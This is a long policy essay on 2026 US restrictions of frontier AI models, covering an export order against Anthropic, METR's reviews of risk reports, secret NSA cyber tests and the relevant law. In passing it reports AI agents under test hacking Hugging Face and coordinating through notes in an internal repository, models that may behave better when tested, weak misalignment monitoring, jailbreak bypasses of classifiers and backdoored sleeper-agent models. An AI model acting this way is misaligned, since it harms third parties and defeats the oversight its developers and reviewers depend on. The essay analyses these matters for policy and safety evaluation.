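Anthropic bore most of the burden of the protections it added to Opus 4 and could have relaxed them later if they proved unnecessary. The June order, by contrast, carried criminal penalties and led to a shutdown that affected users and defenders worldwide, none of whom had any say. Under the decision rule, a more burdensome restriction requires either a higher probability of harm or a larger preventable loss.

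The government has good reason not to leave precaution to developers. A company gets the revenue from releasing a model but may pay for only a small part of the damage if criminals misuse it. Its competitors may also be about to release something similar. A government can impose the same limits on all of them, so that no company loses customers by being careful.

The June order applied to one company, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Nobody can rule out a dangerous bypass of any powerful model, so a government that can act on this doubt alone can restrict any company it chooses. A state that uses a "cannot rule out" standard should therefore apply it to every model of similar ability and start with the least restrictive measure that would help. For a public model, this might be closer monitoring or a limit on certain requests rather than withdrawal.

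### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Outside reviewers can check whether a developer's evidence supports its claims. METR has done this several times for Anthropic, though not for the jailbreak. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend.

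Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

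A claim can therefore be probably true and still poorly supported. The review would favour Anthropic under a rule that restricts models only when someone shows a high risk, but it would count against the company if developers had to prove that the risk was low. Confidence based on a model's limited ability also weakens as models become stronger.

Anthropic builds its argument from many separate claims. For example, it concludes that unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", based on its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, its actual training methods, and its tests of the finished models. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but weak evidence can be strong in combination. If each of four independent findings makes a problem three times less likely relative to the alternative, together they turn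 even odds into odds of 81 to 1 against it. If the findings all share a weakness, the combined odds may be little better than the 3 to 1 from a single finding. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that the model may recognise tests and behave better in them.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR says Anthropic's comments did not change any of its conclusions. The veto is still a reason for caution about such reviews, since readers would never see one that the company had blocked. Here, though, Anthropic let METR publish serious criticism.

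METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March 2026, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6, agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak. METR relied partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. Like a run of failed attacks, this is better evidence about common problems than about rare ones. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* again agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

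METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A developer and a well-informed reviewer can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even one the developer set.

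These reviews have little direct bearing on Fable 5 because the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But the report also describes a safeguard that failed unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security implications, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had missed at the time, and revised its earlier assessment of that risk. During those months, an absence of alarms would have been weak evidence that nobody was misusing the models.

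Better reviewers would not fully solve the problem if the claims they review are vague. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that what companies say about losing control of their models is too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was giving her own views, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. On this view, a government should specify a result that tests could contradict, such as how often a certain group of attackers gets a certain kind of help, rather than simply ask a developer to prove that its model is safe.

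### The demand that no bypass be possible

The press reported in June that officials wanted guardrails nobody could get past. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks, so it tries to make jailbreaks "either narrow" or "very expensive to produce". Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but many independent security experts agree.

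One reason is that people can phrase a request in endless ways, and a developer can test only a tiny fraction of them. Another is that harmless and harmful requests can be almost identical. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", small programs that show a flaw is real and that defenders and attackers both use. A classifier given only the request may be unable to tell defenders from attackers, so blocking every attacker would mean blocking defenders too.

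Stopping nearly all attackers' requests can mean blocking many innocent ones. Suppose a model receives a million coding requests, of which 100 come from attackers. A classifier that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the innocent ones will stop 99 attackers' requests and about 10,000 innocent ones. If a stricter setting blocks 99.9% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the innocent ones, it will stop about one more attacker's request and about 40,000 more innocent ones. This might be worthwhile if that one request could lead to a disaster, but not if it would only help someone find a minor flaw.

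Testing also could not confirm that a developer had met a zero-bypass rule, because a bypass could remain undiscovered after a million tests. Officials who followed the rule could therefore never lift a restriction.

Officials still have a good case for a very high bar. A person who discovers a bypass can share it with thousands of others within hours, and a foreign intelligence service that finds one has strong reason to keep it secret, so the developer may not be able to fix it. Other industries also set extremely strict limits where failure would be catastrophic. American aviation guidance, for example, requires that a failure likely to destroy an airliner be expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

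A developer's objection that nobody can meet the standard is also not enough. If a model could do terrible damage and nobody knows how to control access to it, that may be a reason to keep it off the market. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it held back Mythos Preview. The objection is stronger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

The aviation limit is extremely strict but not zero, and engineers can estimate failure rates because metal parts don't adapt as attackers do. A comparable rule for AI would have to specify who the attackers are and how hard they try. It might require, for example, that a hardened system withstand 1,000 hours of attacks by a team of outside experts with a fixed computing budget, and that the developer repair any serious bypass within a day. Officials could allow minor bypasses under such a rule and still withdraw a model that failed. They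 would have to raise the required effort regularly, since attackers can use AI models to search for bypasses, and work that takes experts 1,000 hours now may soon take much less time.

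## Evidence that one side cannot see

A developer could prepare for a rule that its model must withstand 1,000 hours of expert attacks, but only if officials told it about the rule. The US government's main test of AI models' cyber abilities is secret, and so is the score at which a model gets special treatment. Developers, in turn, know things that officials don't, such as how customers use their models and what their unreleased models can do.

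| Evidence | Who holds it | What the other side cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence about foreign hackers and spies | Government | Whether attackers already have tools as good as the model |
| Classified tests and the threshold | Government | Whether the model really exceeds the threshold |
| Findings by other agencies or rival companies | Government | Whether the findings are sound, and whether they all describe the same bypass |
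| Secret test results for competitors' models | Government | Whether officials treat similar models alike |
| Usage logs | Developer | Whether anyone has used a bypass to do harm |
| The inner workings of safeguards | Developer | Whether several layers would fail together |
| Unreleased models and internal test results | Developer | What the next model can do, and who is already using it |

Anthropic was fairly lucky in June because it already knew about Amazon's technique and could run its own tests, even though the directive included no explanation. A developer facing a classified finding would have much less information to work with.

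Officials can have similar trouble judging a developer's safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and a further review that looks for suspicious patterns across a user's account. A government tester with a new account could learn which requests the model refuses, but not whether OpenAI would catch an attacker who worked slowly over three weeks. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching for universal jailbreaks, but officials would also need to know what the search found.

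### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a system for reviewing powerful models before release. According to the order's text on the White House website, it works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials.
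3. The government shares "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
4. A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered.
5. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
6. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access.

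The third step matters most to a developer that disagrees with a result, but its wording would allow the NSA to share everything with that developer or nothing. It mentions assessments but does not require the NSA to share the test problems, the method or the threshold. It also sets no deadline and does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the decision rests with the NSA, an intelligence agency, and not with a civilian body such as NIST. CAISI, which is part of NIST, has published detailed test results, whereas the NSA's work depends on keeping its methods secret. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that the European Union's AI Act has public criteria. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its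 training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which a developer can count itself. But the count is a crude guide to how well a model can hack, which the American test is meant to measure directly.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though many press accounts describe them as a period before public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves.

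The section ends by stating that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval for new models. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without some basis in statute. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce used its export powers to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer might therefore decline the voluntary review and still face a restriction under another law. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it to demand its own assessment.

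### GPT-5.6 and the releases that followed

The government tried out this kind of review before it had finished the rules. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026) reported that about 20 partners took part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* added that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to spot threats before hostile governments and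 criminals could use the model.

Axios' source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results included evidence for and against that description. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's most powerful version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. Officials had not published a definition of "Mythos-like", so OpenAI could not show that its model fell outside it.

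OpenAI agreed to the limits but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios. Sending experts is a sensible way to handle evidence that neither side fully understands, because a developer's engineers can quickly spot mistakes in how testers have set up the developer's model.

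OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Axios reported that the administration had given it a "green light", but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies make their own release decisions. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick had wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model, according to a source familiar with his talks with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the official account is right, the government made no decision that OpenAI could have appealed.

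Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July. OpenAI acted first with GPT-6 Astra, telling the administration in August that it was delaying the model because of its possible cyber abilities and promising to work with government agencies on testing it. It released the model on 3 September after strengthening its protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The public evidence for the delay came from OpenAI's internal tests, so this time the government had to take the developer's word.

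### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework required by the order was ready by its 1 August deadline. On 4 August, the White House went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios reported that the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that attended are partly relying on memory.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the companies had not seen the details before the meeting. Both reports could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

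What outsiders know comes mostly from people who were briefed. Their accounts, in Axios, include these points:

- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them after release.
- Several officials, not a single office, carry out the review.
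- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The NSA's secret threshold may be much more precise. If so, a company that knows only the framework could be surprised to learn that its model is covered.

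Companies excluded from the process are worse off. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. These developers would also have to decide whether to volunteer for a review whose terms they have not read.

The White House has since kept the document private. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release in September (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The group also wanted to know which companies take part and what the framework's legal authority is (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret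 rules for AI model release*).

On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The government withheld the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, partly on national-security grounds and said that disclosing the protected material could cause "grave damage". In August, though, a White House official asked about the framework had seemed to imply that it was unclassified, saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified some of the contents later. It would be odd to show a document that sensitive to a group of company staff unless they all had security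 clearances.

Another 28 records are messages telling AI developers which partners could have early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began, to 17 September. Officials therefore seem to have kept approving customers, for at least one model, long after GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

It was also unclear in the autumn whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raised in *The Many Open Questions*. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November before its release, which suggests that companies can still share models with Britain, at least.

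### How secrecy weakens a rebuttal

Suppose the NSA gives a model 40 secret hacking tasks and sets the threshold at 24. The model solves 24, and the NSA tells the developer only that its model is covered. The developer thinks this is a mistake.

To check a result, the developer would normally start by repeating the test. AISI's Zero Energy range had a router error, but AISI published it, so readers could allow for it. If a classified test had a similar fault, the developer could not look for it, and the NSA would have to notice it without outside help.

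The developer also could not compare its model with others on a secret test. Anthropic could make that comparison in June only because it had Amazon's report. If the test is secret, only the government can find out whether a free Chinese model also solves 24 tasks. The developer could ask the NSA to check, but the NSA would not have to answer.

A developer would also find it hard to fix a bypass if the details were kept secret. Anthropic knew which technique its new classifier had to block. Suppose instead that officials tell a developer only that someone has got past its safeguards. If there are 20 plausible techniques, and blocking each one means refusing another 0.5% of innocent requests, a developer that blocked them all might refuse 10% more and still not know whether it had stopped the right one. It could send the government one version after another to test, but that would be slow,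 and officials might not agree to it.

The developer might also want to argue that the NSA had misapplied its own threshold. A model with an even chance of solving each of the 40 tasks, independently of the others, will solve 20 on average. That is well below the threshold of 24, but the model will score 24 or more by luck about 13% of the time. If the NSA runs the test three times and counts only the best score, the chance rises to about 35%. A developer that knew the three scores were 24, 19 and 20 could point out that the average was only 21. Officials might reply that attackers can also try more than once. That debate would be useful, but the developer can't start it if it knows only that its model is covered.

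The NSA may well run better tests than any developer, so a secret finding could easily be correct. But officials who keep it secret give up a simple way to catch mistakes, since nobody has more reason to look for a flaw in the test than the company whose model failed it.

### What has to stay secret

Officials have good reasons to hide the test problems. A realistic test of whether a model can attack a power station might use an unpatched flaw in real control software, and publishing it would help attackers. Publishing a problem based on a method the NSA had seen a foreign intelligence service use could reveal to that service that the NSA was watching it.

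Developers could also train their models on published problems, which would make a model look more dangerous than it was if it were trained to solve them, or safer if it were trained to fail them. They can do this by accident, because they collect training material from all over the internet. Such training may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much worse on the version of ExploitBench with newer flaws.

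These arguments are much weaker for the rest of the test. Officials could tell developers what kinds of skill it covers, how many problems it has, which tools and budget the model gets, and how they score repeated runs. Telling them that the model gets 100 million tokens, for example, would not help it solve a problem it had never seen. CAISI gave most of these details for DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though some of the benchmarks used non-public problems. AISI described Zero Energy in detail, including its faults.

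The same details might reveal a little about what the government thinks foreign attackers can do. Intelligence agencies worry that an enemy can piece together a secret from facts that are harmless on their own. This is a reason to leave out particular details, but hiding the whole method would require a stronger reason, given how much CAISI and AISI already publish.

Deciding whether to disclose the threshold is harder. A developer that knew a model became covered when it solved 24 tasks might adjust its next model to solve 23. The NSA could reduce this risk by telling a developer the threshold only after a test and changing the problems before the next one. It could also share the model's score and the scores of some comparison models, leaving those models unnamed if competitors objected. None of this would reveal the problems. A full record of what the model did during the test would reveal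 more, so the NSA might have to remove large parts of it. Developers' staff with security clearances could perhaps see more, although a commentary quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most people at AI companies have no clearance.

The rules of procedure seem the safest part to publish. A company cannot train a model to exploit officials' deadline for replying, who makes the decision, or the law that authorizes it. Axios noted in August that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. By most accounts, the framework is largely about procedure. It may also describe how the government stores and guards the models, which could help a thief, but officials could black out those passages.

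The government says it cannot separate any part of the 60 pages for release. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the pages, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on it. The government has a stronger reason to withhold the names of trusted partners, since it took them from confidential customer lists and spies might target those companies. Even so, officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming any.

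### What officials have to take on trust

The government can test only the models it knows about. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of Astra's delay. OpenAI had concluded from internal evaluations that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and started monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Officials could not confirm any of this from outside the company.

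A model can do damage before anyone outside its developer can use it. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the incident back to early May and to tests of an unreleased model. AI agents that were struggling with their security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and later used it to share partial exploits and divide up the work. A government review in the last 30 days before release would probably come too late to catch an incident like this. The executive order lets developers approach the government about models still under development, but leaves that decision to them.

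Published reports fill only some of this gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 70 pages long but, according to its contents list, has less than a page on the model's internal deployment. A longer section uses simulations of the company's internal coding work to predict misbehaviour. METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples omitted from the public version of its risk report, so officials who read only what companies publish may be too confident.

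Developers also have reasons to keep secrets. Usage logs contain customers' private work. An attacker who stole a copy of a classifier could try millions of prompts against it without the company noticing, much as a developer could train against a leaked government test. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It adds that companies in the reviews may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results. A company might reasonably let officials examine its safeguards on its own premises but refuse to give them a copy.

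The June order may also have made developers less willing to volunteer bad news. Officials had based much of their case on Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos. A company that expects the government to use its warnings against it has a reason to soften them or to run fewer of the tests that might produce them. OpenAI's experience with Astra was more encouraging. The company told officials about a possible danger, delayed the model, and released it less than a month later.

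## What the law requires the government to show and disclose

A developer that cannot see a secret test depends on what the law entitles it to know, which varies greatly with the law officials choose. The US government has banned Russian antivirus software, undone a Chinese-owned company's purchases and blacklisted Chinese makers of drones and sensors, all on national security grounds. In several of those cases, the government gave the company its reasons in advance, or a court ruled that it should have. In June 2026 it used export law, which requires much less of the government.

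### The legal basis of the June order

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. In 2022, BIS used one to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. A letter is quick and gives foreign buyers no time to stock up, whereas a published rule can take months.

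One of the two provisions Commerce cited in the letter is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This explains why Lutnick wrote about diversion both when he imposed the order and when he lifted it. "Unacceptable risk" is the only standard of proof in that part of the regulation. BIS does not have to show that anyone has diverted the item or share its evidence with the company.

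The order was much broader than the regulation because it applied to all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Britons. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this odd and notes that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce could reasonably reply that a narrower order would not have worked, because a Chinese officer can easily open an account under a Canadian name. But a company cannot respond to that argument unless Commerce makes it.

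The other provision is the Act's section on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows "interim controls", including telling a person that they need a licence, before BIS has written a full rule. But the section covers technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and how well a control would stop it from spreading, so Anthropic's argument that a Chinese model could do the same work would have been directly relevant. Kessler's claim that the law did not require other agencies to review the order is easier to defend under the military-intelligence regulation than under this section.

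### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The deemed export rule exists because people can take knowledge abroad. If an American company shows a foreign engineer the plans for a controlled laser, the engineer can go home and build one. The regulations therefore treat showing the plans as an export to the engineer's home country, even if it happens in the United States. The rule applies only if the company has "released" technology or source code.

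A conversation with Fable 5 probably does not release anything of this kind. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights, however, has access to the model itself. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis as applied to some of Anthropic's foreign staff than to a French student in Boston who used Fable 5 to write code.

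Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access may amount to a slow release. The essay responds that the regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

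Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that a single answer from a model might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. This theory would cover some dangerous answers but not a routine code review. Commerce's letter also restricted the models rather than any particular kind of answer.

There is also a practical argument for the order, though it is mainly a reason to change the law. A spy who rents a hacking tool can do as much damage while using it as one who owns it. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let Commerce control foreigners' use of restricted technology over a network, but the Senate did not pass it that year. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce had clearly had this power already.

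Commerce kept to its interpretation throughout. The letter that let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again removed their licence requirement, "including deemed exports and reexports", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The interpretation also has wide consequences for customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, warns that a company might make a deemed export if its software automatically sends a foreign contractor's requests to a restricted model, even if nobody opens a chat window.

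### What a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires most federal agencies to consult the public before making a rule. It also lets courts strike down decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", which usually means that the agency ignored something important or gave no sensible explanation. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from both the consultation requirement and this court review. A judge therefore could not have struck down Lutnick's letter under the Administrative Procedure Act simply because it gave no basis for the restrictions.

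A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its legal powers. The second argument is difficult to win. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that had challenged its place on an export blacklist. The court held that the company could not use the Administrative Procedure Act and had to show a much more blatant error. The question of whether access is a release suits the second argument because it concerns the limits of Commerce's power, and a judge can answer it without assessing how dangerous Fable 5 is.

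One company, Legion Legaltech, brought such a case against the government on 23 June. It argued that using a model over the internet is not a release, and that Fable and its answers are informational material, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Lutnick lifted the order a week later. The government could now argue that nothing remains for a court to decide, although Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

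BIS's own procedures also normally require it to tell an applicant why it intends to refuse a licence, as far as national security allows, and to give the applicant 20 days to respond. A company can also appeal many BIS decisions to the under secretary in charge, who in this case was Kessler. Neither procedure would have helped Anthropic much on 12 June, because it had about an afternoon to account for millions of users, and Kessler later defended the order to Congress.

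### Laws that give a company more

Commerce has separate powers to restrict technology from countries it considers foreign adversaries. In June 2024 it used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Commerce sent Kaspersky an initial decision with unclassified reasons. Kaspersky replied in writing and offered remedies, including outside checks on its products, but Commerce rejected them. The final decision, which Commerce published, rested on what the Russian government could make Kaspersky do, such as sending a harmful update to customers' computers. Commerce did not have to prove that this had happened. It gave existing customers about 100 days to find a replacement.

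These rules could not have applied to Anthropic because it is an American company. Kaspersky, a Russian supplier, therefore had months to answer an accusation, while Anthropic had a few hours. Some of the difference is justifiable, since Kaspersky had been selling its software for years and officials thought that Fable 5's safeguards had just failed. But the urgency explains only why the first step was fast, since Commerce could have suspended Fable 5 at once and then sent Anthropic its reasons.

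Foreign investors have had a right to see some of the evidence against their deals since 2014, when the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals. Ralls had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The law bars courts from reviewing the President's conclusion that a deal is dangerous, but the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without the due process that the Constitution guarantees. The government had to give Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The two sides settled in 2015.

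The Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies have produced the most litigation. In 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi, partly because its founder had received a state award for entrepreneurs and the company planned to invest in 5G and AI. A judge blocked the listing because this was too little evidence of ties to the Chinese military, and the Pentagon removed the company. In August 2026 another judge stopped the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a drug-services company, after finding factual defects in all three of the Pentagon's reasons (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

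A company can also win on procedure alone. The Pentagon listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, without first showing it any evidence. Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for the D.C. Circuit in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon should have disclosed its unclassified evidence and let Hesai respond before deciding. The Pentagon objected that companies with advance notice might hide their links to the Chinese state. The court rejected this argument because Hesai was publicly traded and already knew that the Pentagon was interested in it. However, the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected its procedure.

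The drone maker DJI lost a similar argument four days earlier. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) explained that DJI claimed only that the listing had largely shut it out of its trade, which was hard to believe of the world's leading drone company. DJI did not develop the argument that won Hesai's case, that the listing automatically excluded it from government contracts. DJI did succeed in challenging the finding that it contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out everything but the heading of that section in the report it gave the company, and a lower court had upheld the finding using other parts of the report. The D.C. Circuit ruled that judges cannot invent reasons for an agency, and sent the case back so that the lower court could read the secret section. The lower court may also decide whether DJI or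 its lawyers can see any of it.

| Case | Notice before the decision | Evidence disclosed | Chance to reply | Standard of proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, export order (2026) | Phone calls the same day | A spoken description, by Anthropic's account | Calls with officials, but no formal procedure | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion | Lifted after 18 days |
| Kaspersky, technology supply chain (2024) | Yes, months before | Unclassified reasons | In writing, with proposed remedies | "Undue or unacceptable risk" | US sales banned |
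| Ralls, foreign investment (2014 ruling) | Yes, of the review | None until the court required it | Yes, but without seeing the evidence | "Credible evidence" of a threat | New procedure ordered, then a settlement |
| Xiaomi, Pentagon list (2021) | No | Only after it sued | None before listing | Substantial evidence | Removed from the list |
| Hesai, Pentagon list (2026 ruling) | No | Only after the decision | None before the decision | Substantial evidence | Won on procedure but stayed on the list |
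| DJI, Pentagon list (2026 ruling) | No | A partly blacked-out report after the decision | It had petitioned for removal, but could not answer the new report first | Substantial evidence | Won on one finding, which a lower court must reconsider |

"Substantial evidence" requires only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, and a court can uphold a decision that it would not have made itself. In DJI's case, the Pentagon had a news article reporting that companies with a certain Chinese government status receive subsidies and tax breaks. The court thought it reasonable to infer that DJI, which had that status, was receiving those benefits, although the company's lawyers denied it.

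DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same status. The court rejected this argument because the Pentagon had never considered those companies and did not have to investigate every similar company before acting. If Anthropic claimed unequal treatment because weaker models could do what Fable 5 did, the government could similarly reply that it had not yet examined those models. Anthropic would do better to present the comparison as evidence of how little risk the order removed.

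It is uncertain whether Anthropic could have used the Hesai ruling against the June order. A company must first show that the government took away something the Constitution protects, and courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Anthropic could have replied that the order also applied to its employees and to customers inside the United States. The government would also have had a stronger case for urgency than it had against Hesai, because an attacker could have used the bypass during a notice period. Courts allow the government to act first and hear objections later, but only if it explains why the particular case cannot wait.

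### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows how a court examines the reasons for a restriction when the law allows it. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two separate courts.

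According to Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026), the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after the two public announcements. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden backdoors. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

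Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said that once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The model also cannot change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone can use it. A monitoring tool records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot interfere with the model.

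The Pentagon offered no evidence to contradict this. Its lawyers said that real-time access was not its "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned model in future. This argument is more serious, because the Pentagon's tests might miss deliberate sabotage. In 2024, Anthropic's own researchers trained models to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But any AI supplier could sabotage a model in this way, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other opaque AI models. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore rested on a lack of trust. MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* summarised the government's justification similarly.

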